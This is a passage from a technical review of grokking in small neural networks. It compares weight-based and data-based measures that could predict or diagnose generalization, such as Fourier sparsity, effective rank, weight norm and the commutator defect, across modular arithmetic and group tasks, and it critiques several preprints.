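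Sivasankar acknowledges this in a revised version with a new title, *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*. The revision withdraws the claim that synchronization causes grokking, because the experiment behind it changed the weight decay, not the synchronization. It also withdraws the claim that the score is the earliest available predictor. Memorization comes before synchronization, and the time of synchronization is a poor predictor of the time of grokking. The revision drops the modular addition results, but the original figures still circulate. Truong, for example, cites the lead of 500 to 3,000 steps.

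The revision replaces the shuffle with a comparison against 200 untrained networks for each task and requires the score to stay above its threshold for 500 steps. It also shows how easily a low threshold can produce a lead. In one task, the network adds pairs of numbers component by component, modulo 5. Sivasankar put the 25 possible answers in random order, which hides much of the structure, and then scored the neurons with a more lenient Fourier measure. The score passed a threshold of 0.80 before grokking in 1 of 20 runs, and a threshold of 0.50 in 19 of 20.

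### Measures from other studies

Most other studies use different networks and define the onset differently, so their figures cannot be compared directly with those of Mehendale and Chopra. Two of them propose signals that need data. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, groups held-out examples by their correct answer, then divides the distance between the group centers in the network's second-to-last layer by the spread within the groups. The warning comes when this ratio reaches 2.5 times its baseline value.

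*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* uses the commutator defect, which measures how much the order of training steps matters. It compares the weights reached by a step on batch A and then batch B with those reached by a step on B and then A, starting from the same weights. The defect is the distance between the two end points, divided by the product of the lengths of the steps on A and B from the starting weights. It is zero where the gradient is constant and grows where the loss surface curves.

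| Measure | When it moves | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Commutator defect | 600–1,600 steps before generalization, in modular arithmetic | Training pairs |
| Golwala's distance ratio | Before the transition, by 9–73% of the training budget | Held-out pairs with answers |
| Gini coefficient of W_E and W_L (Nanda and colleagues) | Rises sharply while test loss drops | Weights, Fourier basis |
| Weight norm (Golwala) | After the transition | Weights |
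| Effective rank of the embedding in MLPs (Truong) | Completes its fall about 18,000 steps after accuracy reaches 90% | Weights |

The two measures that change before test accuracy improves both require data, while the three weight-only measures change during or after the transition. These results and the IPR results are fairly consistent. The weight-only measures that change early also change in networks that fail to generalize, and those that distinguish these networks from successful ones, such as the rank of W_in, do so only when test accuracy is already rising.

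Some other weight-only measures change along with test accuracy or after it. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* defines two scores on the embedding and the neuron-logit map. The Fourier frequency density is low when a few frequencies dominate, and the Fourier coefficient ratio is low when the weights use mostly cosines or mostly sines. The density suits addition and the ratio suits multiplication, so an observer has to know the operation to choose between them. Both scores fall along with the late improvement in test accuracy. Truong also cites work by Tang and colleagues in which the topology of the embedding changed about 1,000 steps after test accuracy rose.

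Of the two data-based signals, the commutator defect is the better candidate for an early warning because it needs only training pairs. The preprint reports that it appeared before generalization in all 15 grokked runs on Dyck, a bracket task, and, on SCAN, a command task, in all 11 grokked runs where it could be detected. In modular arithmetic, suppressing the part of the gradient that points away from the main path of training prevented grokking, but increasing the defect did not make grokking happen sooner.

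The size of the lead is a reason for caution. On SCAN, the fitted lead is

$$\Delta t = 0.149\; t_{\mathrm{grok}}^{1.18},$$

where t_grok is the step at which the network generalizes. For a network that groks at step 1,700, this gives about 970 steps, or 57% of the run. The share grows with the length of the run, and at about 39,000 steps the formula gives a lead as long as the whole run. The formula cannot hold for the slowest run on SCAN, which took about 115,000 steps. The preprint reports that the warning window covers 90–97% of training at slow learning rates. The defect therefore rises within the first 3–10% of such a run, which may have more to do with the end of memorization than with an approaching transition. Counting how often the defect passes its threshold in networks that never generalize would help to settle this.

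Golwala's ratio requires held-out answers, so it fails the third condition, but it moves sooner than test accuracy. Golwala uses it to stop training early, which cuts training by 18.6% on average. He also tested a slow running average of the gradients, taken from a method for speeding up grokking, as a passive detector. The standard deviation of its lead across seeds was larger than the mean.

### Does the norm lead or lag?

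Golwala reports that the weight norm "consistently lags the transition". In the runs of Nanda and colleagues, the norm declines slowly at first and falls more steeply later. The two findings are compatible if Golwala is timing the steeper fall.

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), a September preprint, tries to derive a threshold for generalization from the norm's decline. It tracks the norm every 100 steps in 20 configurations, 14 of which had a clear gap between memorizing and generalizing. In all 14, the norm was lower at generalization than at memorization, with a median ratio of 0.42 and an interquartile range of 0.31 to 0.54. The preprint conjectures that the network generalizes when the ratio crosses a threshold between 0.3 and 0.5.

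The weight norm would work poorly as a warning. About a quarter of the runs generalized while the norm was still above 0.54 of its value at memorization, so a warning set at 0.5 would have come too late for them. For the run at the lower quartile, the same warning would have come with more than a quarter of the norm's total fall still to come. The sample also doesn't show how far the norm falls in networks that never generalize, whose weights also shrink under weight decay.

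The same preprint reports that the norm at memorization did not predict when a network would grok (rank correlation 0.06). Networks whose norm fell faster did grok sooner. But the rate of this fall depends strongly on the learning rate and weight decay, so some of its predictive power may only reflect those settings.

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) argues that the norm is the wrong quantity to watch. It tracks the entropy of a spectrum computed from the network's representations; effective rank is the exponential of this kind of entropy. In a control with matched norms (n = 30, p = 0.00005), the preprint finds that a fall in entropy, not a change in the norm, comes just before generalization. This seems to conflict with Truong's result that the embedding finishes compressing long after the network generalizes. The two results may describe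 different stages of compression, since a fall can begin before the onset of generalization and end well after it, as it did for W_in in Mehendale and Chopra's transformers. Representations and weight matrices can also compress at different times.

### False alarms and the time of the transition

Truong describes a group of 2026 studies that focus on detecting grokking. In one, Wang and colleagues (not the Wang group that derived the Fourier waves) track several signals over training, including effective rank. They fit a simple forecasting rule to the signals' recent history and use the rule's errors to tell runs that will grok from runs that will not. According to Truong, they report how the choice of threshold trades false alarms against lead time. In another, Verma presents low-compute checks, run during training, for whether a transformer's weight decay is in the range where it groks.

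The trade-off between lead and false alarms describes a warning better than a single lead does. The spectral IPR in the transformer is a small example. With a window of 2,500 steps, it had a median lead of 3,125 steps and gave seven false alarms in seven. With a window of 10,000 steps, the lead was 750 steps and there were three false alarms. A lead reported without its false-alarm count is not very informative, because a researcher can usually lengthen the lead by lowering the threshold or shortening the baseline.

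A warning also does not show when the transition will happen, as Nanda and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody knows in advance what level a smooth measure has to reach. In the transformers of Mehendale and Chopra, average excluded loss was 4.8 at 3,000 steps before the onset and 16.6 at 500 steps before it, then varied between about 14 and 18. Someone who sees a value of 8 can infer that the network relies on the key frequencies more than it did before, but estimating how many steps remain requires finished runs with the same architecture, modulus and weight decay. Even these transformers, which differed only in their seeds, grokked anywhere between steps 6,500 and 21,000.

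## When do the weights give a wrong or incomplete picture?

Besides the networks that give false alarms, some networks add correctly even though their weights lack the expected sign. Two networks can also have equally sparse, low-rank weights and still compute their answers differently. Both problems occur in modular addition, where researchers know what to look for. Even after a network has finished learning, its weights can give a wrong picture of which directions it needs and whether it still generalizes.

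### Dropout: generalizing without a sparse embedding

Six networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with dropout in place of weight decay grokked, three at a dropout rate of p = 0.2 and three at p = 0.5. They reached test accuracy of about 99.6% and above 99.95% respectively. Their weights look very different from those of the 21 networks trained with weight decay:

| Training | Gini of W_E | Gini of W_L | Key frequencies | Variance in the scores that the waves explain |
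|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.55–0.80 | 0.68–0.91 | 2–5 | 64–99% |
| Dropout, p = 0.5 | 0.20–0.26 | 0.49–0.56 | 5–7 | 86–89% |
| Dropout, p = 0.2 | 0.19–0.20 | 0.45–0.46 | 8–9 | 71–74% |

The last column shows that the dropout networks also add with waves, but an observer who expected an embedding score of at least 0.55 would conclude that they had not learned to add. If the unused frequencies all have equal norms, nine key frequencies hold only about 60% of the total squared norm at a score of 0.19, compared with about 97% at a score of 0.55.

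Nanda and colleagues speculate about two causes. Networks with dropout seem to take much longer to grok, so these may not have trained for long enough. Dropout can also remove any neuron at any step, so the networks need redundancy, which could explain why they use more frequencies. The first explanation fits the p = 0.2 networks, whose test loss was still between 0.2 and 0.45. It fits the p = 0.5 networks less well, since two of them reached a test loss below 10⁻⁸ with embedding scores of only 0.25 and 0.26.

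The lack of weight decay may also matter. The Gini coefficient rises steeply only when the frequencies outside the key ones shrink, and dropout on the neurons puts no direct pressure on the embedding to shrink. Random initial weights at unused frequencies can therefore remain as long as they do no harm. If so, the Gini coefficient partly measures how much training has reduced the initial noise. Training with both dropout and weight decay would help test this.

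### Sparse neurons in a matrix that uses every frequency

The squaring MLP of Mehendale and Chopra also generalizes without a sparse weight matrix. Its individual neurons are sparse, with an average Fourier IPR of 0.46, close to the 0.5 of a neuron tuned to one frequency. But 45 of the 48 frequencies are needed to account for 99% of the squared strength of the first weight matrix, W₁.

As in Gromov's exact solution, each neuron settles on one frequency, and the 128 neurons cover nearly all of the frequencies. The spread across frequencies hardly changes as the network learns to generalize. About 41 frequencies held 90% of the squared strength at step 10,000, when test accuracy was 37%, and about 38 did at step 20,000, when accuracy was 100%. If the strength were spread perfectly evenly, it would take 43 frequencies to reach 90%.

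The loss function is one reason why this network uses so many frequencies. It trains on the mean squared error, which asks for an output of exactly 1 for the right answer and 0 for the other 96. The waves can only produce that if all of them are present:

$$\frac{1}{97}\sum_{k=0}^{96}\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{97} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c \text{ is the right answer,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

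Gromov describes his network's solution as a complete set of waves that add up to a single spike. Leaving out one frequency removes two of the 97 equal terms and changes the outputs by √(2/97), or about 14%. Cross-entropy, the standard transformer's loss, only pushes the right answer's score above the others, which a few frequencies can do.

The choice of loss function doesn't fully explain the difference. When Mehendale and Chopra trained the same MLP with cross-entropy, its outputs still depended on about 120 of the 128 directions in W₁ just after grokking, and this number fell to between 70 and 81 only much later. The neurons were also less sparse, with an average IPR of about 0.3, although all ten runs at the two higher learning rates grokked.

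The other reason is that this MLP has no embedding. W₁ has separate weights for a and b, so each frequency takes up four directions, a cosine and a sine for each input number. All 48 frequencies would need 192 directions, but the matrix has only 128. In a network with a learned embedding, both numbers pass through the same matrix W_E, so each frequency takes up only two directions. The next layer receives only what W_E passes on, and weight decay on two matrices in a row favors a product of low rank.

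This fits results from other studies of MLPs with learned embeddings. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, five frequencies held about 75% of the embedding's squared strength, and in Truong's long runs the embedding's effective rank fell to about 4 to 7. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* gives a theoretical reason, predicting that networks with trainable embeddings or more than one hidden layer need a number of frequencies that grows only logarithmically with the modulus, and reports experiments that agree.

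For an MLP without an embedding, the inverse participation ratio (IPR) of individual neurons is a better sign of generalization than any score for the whole matrix, though it also falsely indicates generalization in networks trained on random answers. Other signs fail in other setups. The weight norm can rise while a network groks under an ℓ1 penalty, and the rank of an embedding can stay high for thousands of steps after the network generalizes.

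### Clock and Pizza: similar weights, different computations

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared one-layer transformers that had ordinary attention with others whose attention was fixed to weigh both input numbers equally. Both kinds learned modular addition and placed the numbers on circles at a few frequencies, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that they used different algorithms. The networks with ordinary attention used the Fourier multiplication algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found, which Zhong and colleagues called the Clock because it adds angles as a clock hand does.

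They called the other the Pizza. It starts by averaging the two embedding vectors instead of multiplying their components. Write θ_a and θ_b for the angles of the two numbers at some frequency. The midpoint between their points on the circle is

$$\frac12\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b\\ \sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b\end{pmatrix} = \cos\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\\[2pt] \sin\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\end{pmatrix}.$$

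The midpoint lies on a line through the center of the circle, and the line's direction depends only on the sum of the angles. Pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on the same line, and the lines for different sums divide the disc like slices of a pizza.

The line gives half the summed angle, and the midpoint can fall on either side of the center. Absolute values solve both problems, because |cos(t/2)| − |sin(t/2)| is approximately cos t. ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value by adding max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The score for answer c at frequency k is then approximately

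$$\left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big).$$

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first depends on the difference between the two numbers and can be close to zero. For 54 + 50 modulo 113, the difference is 4, which at frequency 14 puts the two numbers on almost opposite sides of the circle. Their midpoint is therefore close to the center, and the score shrinks to 1.4% of its full height. At frequency 35, the same pair's score is 73% of its full height. A Pizza network therefore needs several frequencies, both to break near-ties and to handle pairs that score weakly at some frequencies.

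Fourier sparsity and effective rank can be the same for a network that uses the Clock algorithm and one that uses the Pizza algorithm. In both networks, the embedding consists of cosines and sines at a few frequencies. The columns of the neuron-logit map do too, because both algorithms' logits are sums of cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c). The weight norm doesn't identify the algorithm either.

Running the network on many pairs distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza. The right answer's score is the same for all pairs in the Clock, but in the Pizza it varies with a − b, following the first factor above. The main network looks like a Clock because waves in a + b − c explained 95% of the variance in its scores, and they would explain only 8/π², or 81%, for an ideal Pizza whose frequencies are equally strong.

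Gradients can also help tell Pizza and Clock networks apart. A Pizza network receives only the sum of the two embedding vectors, so its gradients with respect to the two vectors are identical. In an ideal Clock, the gradients differ in direction by the angle θ_a − θ_b, and their cosine similarity averages to zero over all pairs. Zhong and colleagues measured a similarity of about 99% in the network with fixed attention and about 33% in the one with ordinary attention.

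Whether these are two algorithms is disputed. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* argues that earlier work mistook differences between neurons for differences between algorithms, and that MLPs and transformers all implement one abstract procedure, the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and together the frequencies leave only one. For example, when the network computes 100 + 50, frequency 35 rules out the wrong answers that frequency 14 leaves nearly tied with the right one.

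The Clock and the Pizza both add with waves, but they differ in how the size of the score depends on the input pair. This affects which pairs a network gets wrong when it is damaged or only partly trained. They can be treated as one algorithm when the question is whether a network adds with waves, but not when predicting its errors.

Two networks can also compute the same thing with weights that look different. Mehendale and Chopra found that MLPs with different random starting points had different strongest frequencies, and that their main weight directions overlapped no more than random ones. When they fed the neuron outputs of one network into the output layer of another, accuracy was 1%, which is chance. When they first rotated the outputs to match the second network, using a rotation fitted on the training pairs, accuracy was 96%. The same procedure gave about 1% for a network that had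 learned multiplication, so the rotation alone doesn't explain the match.

### Weak directions that the network needs

A falling effective rank suggests that a matrix's weak singular directions matter less and less. But in the squaring MLP of Mehendale and Chopra, whose effective rank fell late in training because the strongest directions grew, the 63 weakest of the 128 directions came to matter more:

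| | Step 20,000 | Step 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank of W₁ | 114.4 | 104.0 |
| Share of the squared norm in the 63 weakest directions | 19% | 11% |
| Test accuracy of the full network | 100% | 100% |
| Test accuracy without the 63 weakest directions | 99.1% | 57.7% |

The squaring explains this. If a neuron receives h_top from the strong directions and h_rest from the weak ones, its output is

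$$(h_{\text{top}} + h_{\text{rest}})^2 = h_{\text{top}}^2 + 2h_{\text{top}}h_{\text{rest}} + h_{\text{rest}}^2.$$

Removing the weak directions also removes the middle term, which grows with the strong directions even if the weak ones stay the same. Over this period, that term's effect on the outputs nearly doubled, while the margin of the right answer grew by only 30%.

*Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (Xu, 2026, preprint) studies transformers with two or four layers that learn addition, multiplication and x² + y² modulo 97 at once. Each operation has its own last layer and shares the rest. Xu took the change in each shared weight matrix over training and kept only its k strongest singular directions, truncating all the matrices together. Accuracy stayed at chance at k = 50, although these directions held about 88% of the squared size of the change. It recovered only at around k = 80 to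 100, out of 128 directions in the smaller networks.

Xu's summary puts accuracy at k = 64 at about 1%, but the detailed results range from 3% to 87%. Accuracy was lowest with strong weight decay. In the smallest network, it was 67% at a decay of 0.1 and 3.5% at a decay of 1.

Xu concludes that the learned algorithms depend on weak directions spread over all the matrices. The experiment may show something else, because it truncated the change in the weights rather than the final weights. At a decay of 0.1, the smallest network trained for about 157,000 steps, enough to shrink a weight by a factor of several million if the gradient doesn't sustain it. The change in each matrix therefore cancels almost all of the random starting values. Truncating the weak part of the change makes this cancellation incomplete, so some of the starting noise remains when the rest is added back to the starting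 weights. This noise would do the most damage under strong decay, where the final weights tend to be smallest.

The singular values support this reading. In a large square matrix of random numbers, about 51% of the directions hold 90% of the squared size, and about 77% hold 99%. Xu's figures for the changes are 44–52% and 77–80%. These are close to the random figures, so we can learn little about the solution from them. Truncating the final matrices would settle the question. In the one-layer transformer of Mehendale and Chopra, the 8 to 13 strongest directions of a single final matrix preserved 99% of the test accuracy, while random subspaces of the same size left it at 12.5% or less. That network learned only one operation and had no LayerNorm, so the comparison isn't exact.

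*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) also reports that rank 64 fails and rank 128 works in networks that learn several operations, and that rescaling the weights by 5% reduces accuracy to chance. Mehendale and Chopra's MLP was much more robust. It kept 71% accuracy after they added random noise to both weight matrices, with a standard deviation 30% that of the weights.

Xu did find a way to compress the networks, but it requires checkpoints saved during training. Xu used these to find the main directions along which all the weights had moved together, then projected the final change onto them. Five such directions recovered 93–99% of the original accuracy. This result is weaker than it sounds because the training path ends at the final weights, so its main directions are likely to point towards them.

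The weights also don't show which part of the network does which operation. In a network trained on three tasks, every matrix contributed to all three, and Xu could separate the tasks only by using gradients of each task's loss. Removing ten gradient directions for addition cut addition accuracy by 10–35 percentage points and left the other two tasks within 1% of their original accuracy.

### Generalization that fades after grokking

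A network that has generalized can also lose that ability without any change to its data. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, a February 2026 preprint, Prakash and Martin trained an MLP to classify handwritten digits using 1,000 images and a standard-size one-layer transformer to do modular addition, both for much longer than usual. Training accuracy remained perfect in both.

According to the abstract, test accuracy fell back to chance, but the reported figures show a smaller fall. In modular addition, where chance is below 1%, accuracy averaged 97% after grokking and 68% in the late phase. The digit classifier, for which chance is 10%, fell to about 50% after about a million steps without weight decay. With a small weight decay of 0.01, its accuracy dropped only slightly and then leveled off. This late drop differs from the ungrokking that Varma and colleagues produced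 by shrinking the training set.

The weight norm of the classifier gave no sign of the change. Without weight decay, the norm rose throughout training, both while the network was learning to generalize and while it was losing the ability. Prakash and Martin therefore propose another weight-only signal, the correlation trap, which they detect in three steps:

1. Shuffle all the entries of a weight matrix at random, which destroys any pattern but keeps the same numbers.
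2. Compute the squared singular values of the shuffled matrix and compare them with the range that random matrix theory predicts for ordinary random entries.
3. Count the values that lie far above the top of that range.

A single very large weight is enough to create a trap, because shuffling the weights moves it but doesn't shrink it. The classifier had no traps before or at its peak accuracy, but its first layer had 7.5 on average in the late phase. The addition transformer also gained traps as its test accuracy fell.

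Traps are less informative about how much accuracy a network has lost. The classifier trained with weight decay developed two in its first layer and one in its second, although its accuracy hardly fell. Prakash and Martin also track an exponent α, ideally about 2, that describes how quickly the distribution of squared singular values falls off at large values. In the late phase, the average α fell to 1.1 in the classifier but rose above 2 in the addition transformer, so an observer would have to know which way α moves on a given task before using it.

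### What each case requires beyond the weights

Most of these cases require running the network, but they differ in what an observer has to run and whether the observer needs the correct answers.

| Case | What the weights show | What an observer also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | A spread-out embedding | Runs on input pairs, to check whether waves in a + b explain the scores |
| MLP without an embedding | A matrix that uses nearly every frequency | Scores for individual neurons, and held-out answers to rule out memorization |
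| Clock or Pizza | Few frequencies and low rank in both | Outputs across many pairs, or gradients; no correct answers |
| Same solution in different coordinates | Different strongest frequencies | Neuron outputs of both networks on the same inputs |
| Weak singular directions | A falling effective rank | Outputs of the truncated final network, compared with the original |
| Late loss of generalization | Correlation traps, in the two networks tested | Held-out answers, checked again as training continues |

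## Can the measures be used where the algorithm is not known in advance?

Nanda and colleagues knew which waves to look for because they had reverse-engineered the trained network, using ablations and runs on every input pair. For most tasks, nobody has done this analysis, so nobody knows which basis would make the weights sparse.

The weight norm and effective rank can be computed for any network without knowing its algorithm, but they reveal less about what the network is learning. A falling rank shows that a matrix acts along fewer directions, but not what those directions represent. Rank can also fall for reasons unrelated to generalization, as in the query matrices that ended at rank 4 whether or not the network grokked.

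### Multiplication is addition in a different order

The right basis can differ even between similar tasks. Networks also grok multiplication modulo P, but their embeddings look unstructured in the ordinary Fourier basis. The structure appears when one reorders the input numbers.

Any number times zero is zero, so zero can be left out. For every prime P there is a number g, called a generator, whose powers modulo P take every value from 1 to P − 1 before they repeat. The discrete logarithm of a is the exponent i for which gⁱ leaves remainder a when divided by P. Multiplying two powers of g adds their exponents, so multiplication modulo P is the same as addition of logarithms modulo P − 1.

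For P = 7, the number 3 is a generator. Its powers 3⁰ to 3⁵ leave remainders 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 when divided by 7, and 3⁶ leaves 1 again. The product of 4 and 5 can be found by adding their logarithms, which are also 4 and 5, to get 9, or 3 modulo 6. The answer is the remainder of 3³ = 27, which is 6. Direct multiplication agrees, because 20 also leaves 6.

A network can therefore multiply by rotation if it turns each number by an angle proportional to its logarithm. At the lowest frequency, each step of the logarithm is 60°, and one row of the embedding would be cos(60° × log a):

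| Number a | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Embedding entry | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

In this order the entries jump up and down. Sorted by logarithm (1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5), they are 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 and 0.5, which is one full cycle of a cosine.

An ordinary Fourier transform of this row, with 0 as the entry for the number zero, gives strengths of 0.29, 0.46 and 0.75 at the three frequencies. Adding the matching sine row makes the combined strength exactly equal at all three, so the Gini coefficient is 0, the value for no structure. After reordering, the same two rows have all their strength at one frequency and score 0.67, the highest possible value with three frequencies.

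The same thing happens at every prime, because the Gauss sum behind it has the same size at every frequency. At P = 113, an embedding would score about 0 in ordinary order and 0.91 in logarithmic order if it had five such waves, each with its own directions and an equally strong cosine and sine.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a preprint, found this pattern in a transformer that had grokked multiplication. The singular components of its embedding all looked like noise with the inputs in ordinary order, but several were sinusoidal in logarithmic order. The effective rank was 10.3 out of a possible 112, about what five frequencies would need. Reordering the inputs doesn't change the rank, so a researcher who hadn't thought of logarithms could still have seen that the embedding was highly structured, but not what the structure was. The analysis covers only the network after grokking, so it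 doesn't show when the rank fell.

The pattern also appears outside neural networks. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) applied the same reordering to the feature matrix of a learning method without neurons, trained on multiplication and division. The reordered matrix contained circulant blocks, in which each row is the row above shifted by one place. Fourier waves are eigenvectors of any circulant block.

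AlquBoj and colleagues point out that multiplication modulo P without zero is the same task as addition modulo P − 1 for a network with a learned embedding, because the network learns a separate vector for each number whatever its label. Their MLP without an embedding learned addition but failed completely on multiplication. Mehendale and Chopra's squaring MLP also has no embedding but learned multiplication, so not every such network fails. The difference may come from how the numbers are fed into the network.

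In *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, Sivasankar measured how much structure is hidden when the inputs are put in the wrong order. He built an artificial layer in which every neuron carried the same multiplicative wave at modulus 97, with random phases, and scored how far the neurons agreed on a frequency. The score was 1.00 in logarithmic order. In ordinary order the median was 0.35, slightly lower than the 0.40 for random orders, so a reader would have no reason to suspect that every neuron agreed. This score uses neuron outputs, but a weight-only Fourier score has the same problem.

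### Two scores for different operations

Furuta and colleagues took another approach in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*. They kept the ordinary Fourier basis, trained networks on many operations, and looked for any regularity in the results. They then defined two scores that capture what they saw. Let μ_k be the list of cosine coefficients at frequency k, one for each row of the weight matrix, and ν_k the list of sine coefficients. With K = 48 frequencies at modulus 97, the Fourier frequency density (FFD) is

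$$\mathrm{FFD} = \frac{1}{2K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\mathbb{1}\!\left[\frac{\|\mu_k\|}{\max_i\|\mu_i\|} > 0.5\right] + \mathbb{1}\!\left[\frac{\|\nu_k\|}{\max_j\|\nu_j\|} > 0.5\right]\right),$$

where 𝟙 is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. It is the share of components that are more than half as strong as the strongest of their kind. The Fourier coefficient ratio (FCR) is

$$\mathrm{FCR} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\min\!\left(\frac{\|\mu_k\|}{\|\nu_k\|},\; \frac{\|\nu_k\|}{\|\mu_k\|}\right),$$

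which is 1 when cosines and sines are equally strong at each frequency and close to 0 when one kind dominates.

They trained one-layer transformers without LayerNorm on 30% of the pairs, with three seeds for each operation. These are the results for the embedding:

| Operation | FFD | FCR |
|---|---|---|
| a + b, a − b | Falls | Stays high |
| a × b | Stays at 1.0 | Falls |
| ab + b | Falls | Falls |
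| aⁿ + bⁿ | Falls more if n is odd | Falls more if n is even |
| a² + ab + b² | Doesn't change | No clear pattern |

In multiplication, a wave in the logarithm spreads its strength evenly over the ordinary frequencies, so nearly all of them count toward FFD, which stays at 1.0. FCR can still fall because going from a to P − a moves the logarithm by exactly half its range. A wave with an even frequency therefore has the same value at a and P − a and contains only ordinary cosines, while a wave with an odd frequency changes sign and contains only sines. In the example for P = 7, the wave has frequency 1, and its entries for 1 and 6 are 1 and −1.

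Furuta and colleagues found that cosines dominated, so the even waves probably carry most of the strength. They can't carry all of it, because a network with only even waves would give c and P − c the same score. The effect of n has a similar explanation. If n is even, a and P − a have the same nth power, so the network doesn't need to embed them differently, and cosines are enough.

Since FFD suits addition and FCR suits multiplication, an observer who doesn't know the operation has to track both, and a flat score is ambiguous. For a² + ab + b², FFD did not change, and the network did not generalize on 30% of the pairs. Furuta and colleagues attribute the failure to the expression having no factors. Modulo 97 it does factor, as (a − 35b)(a − 61b), but neither score was designed for the structure that this factorization would produce.

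Another of their experiments supports the logarithm account. They took a transformer that had grokked addition, froze everything except the embedding and unembedding, and trained it on multiplication. With little training data, it grokked sooner than a network trained from scratch. Freezing an embedding from addition instead made multiplication harder to learn. One would expect these results if the network multiplies by adding logarithms, because the attention heads and neurons can perform the same computation for both tasks and only the tables that turn numbers into waves must change. But the test is not entirely reliable, since a frozen transformer from subtraction did not even help with subtraction.

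### From frequencies to representations

Modular addition and multiplication both form groups, which are sets in which any two elements combine into a third and every combination can be undone. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda worked out what replaces Fourier frequencies when a network learns some other group.

The replacement is a representation, which assigns a square matrix ρ(a) to each element a so that

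$$\rho(a)\,\rho(b) = \rho(ab),$$

where ab is the combination of a and b. For addition modulo 113, frequency k is a representation that assigns to n the 2 × 2 matrix rotating by w_k n. Multiplying two such matrices adds their angles. Each finite group has a fixed list of irreducible representations, the ones that cannot be split into smaller ones, and these play the part of the frequencies.

The algorithm has the same three parts as before. The embeddings store the entries of ρ(a) and ρ(b), the neurons multiply these matrices, and the unembedding scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c)⁻¹. If c is the right answer, this matrix is the identity, which has the largest possible trace. For rotations the trace is 2cos(w_k(a + b − c)), twice the score in the Fourier algorithm.

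Their main network is an MLP that composes permutations of five objects. There are 120 permutations and seven irreducible representations, with matrices of size 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. Each matrix entry gives a list of 120 numbers, one per permutation, so the seven representations together give 1 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 36 = 120 lists. Projecting the embedding onto these lists is the counterpart of the Fourier transform.

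The trained network used two of the seven representations. The size-1 "sign" representation, which records whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps, accounted for 7% of the variance of the embeddings, and the size-4 "standard" representation accounted for the other 93%. The rank was 1 + 16 = 17, compared with a possible 120, so the rule of two directions per frequency becomes d² directions per representation of size d. Ablating these directions from the unembedding raised the loss to 4.80, no better than guessing, which confirmed that the network depended on them.

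Someone who knows the group can compute each representation's share from the weights at any checkpoint, but a rising share doesn't necessarily mean the network is about to generalize. In the main run, the sign representation appeared in the scores around epoch 250 and the standard representation only around epoch 50,000. The sign representation alone can rule out half of the 120 answers but cannot identify the correct one. If the representations appear in the embedding in the same order, a sparsity measure could change tens of thousands of epochs before the network could answer unseen questions.

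One also cannot predict which representations to watch for. Over 50 seeds, most networks learned two, usually sign and standard, but which ones and how many varied, and none learned the size-6 representation. The networks learned the standard representation more often than another of the same size that performs better for a given weight norm, so efficiency does not determine which representations a network learns.

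Chughtai and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven groups, with four seeds each for MLPs and transformers. In every case, the key representations explained at least 93% of the variance in the embedding and output matrices. They computed these figures on finished networks, after identifying the key representations from those networks' scores. They also tracked restricted and excluded loss during training on permutations and found the same three phases as in modular addition, but both measures require running the network.

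### Looking for a basis in the weights

If nobody knows the right basis, the singular vectors of a weight matrix may suggest one. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) studied a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one at a time and updates a hidden state of 256 numbers. After training on addition modulo 113, the network used six frequencies. The embedding, the unembedding and the matrix that feeds inputs into the hidden state each needed 12 singular directions for perfect accuracy, two per frequency. The matrix that updates the hidden state needed 32.

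In the unembedding, the 12 singular vectors formed six pairs, each dominated by one frequency. Plotting them against the possible answers would have shown waves without a Fourier transform, if the answers were in a suitable order. In the other matrices, the singular vectors mixed frequencies. For example, the strongest one in the embedding combined frequencies 47 and 29. This is a general weakness of singular value decomposition, because directions with nearly equal singular values can mix freely.

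Rangamani also repeated the experiment with 30% to 70% of the pairs used for training and found six to eight frequencies, again with two directions each. He analyzed only the final weights, after 20,000 epochs, although test loss had reached zero at about epoch 4,000. The study therefore extends the link between sparsity and rank to another architecture but can't show whether either measure changes before generalization.

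A simpler approach is to ignore the order of the inputs and look at how the embedding's values are distributed. Salah and Yevick (2025), in *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, did this for an MLP trained on addition modulo 53. The values were normally distributed at first and later formed two peaks near +0.4 and −0.4. The peaks formed as test accuracy rose, and settled in the same place whatever the scale or shape of the initial distribution. Even when all the values started between 0.4 and 0.8, they first moved towards zero and then split.

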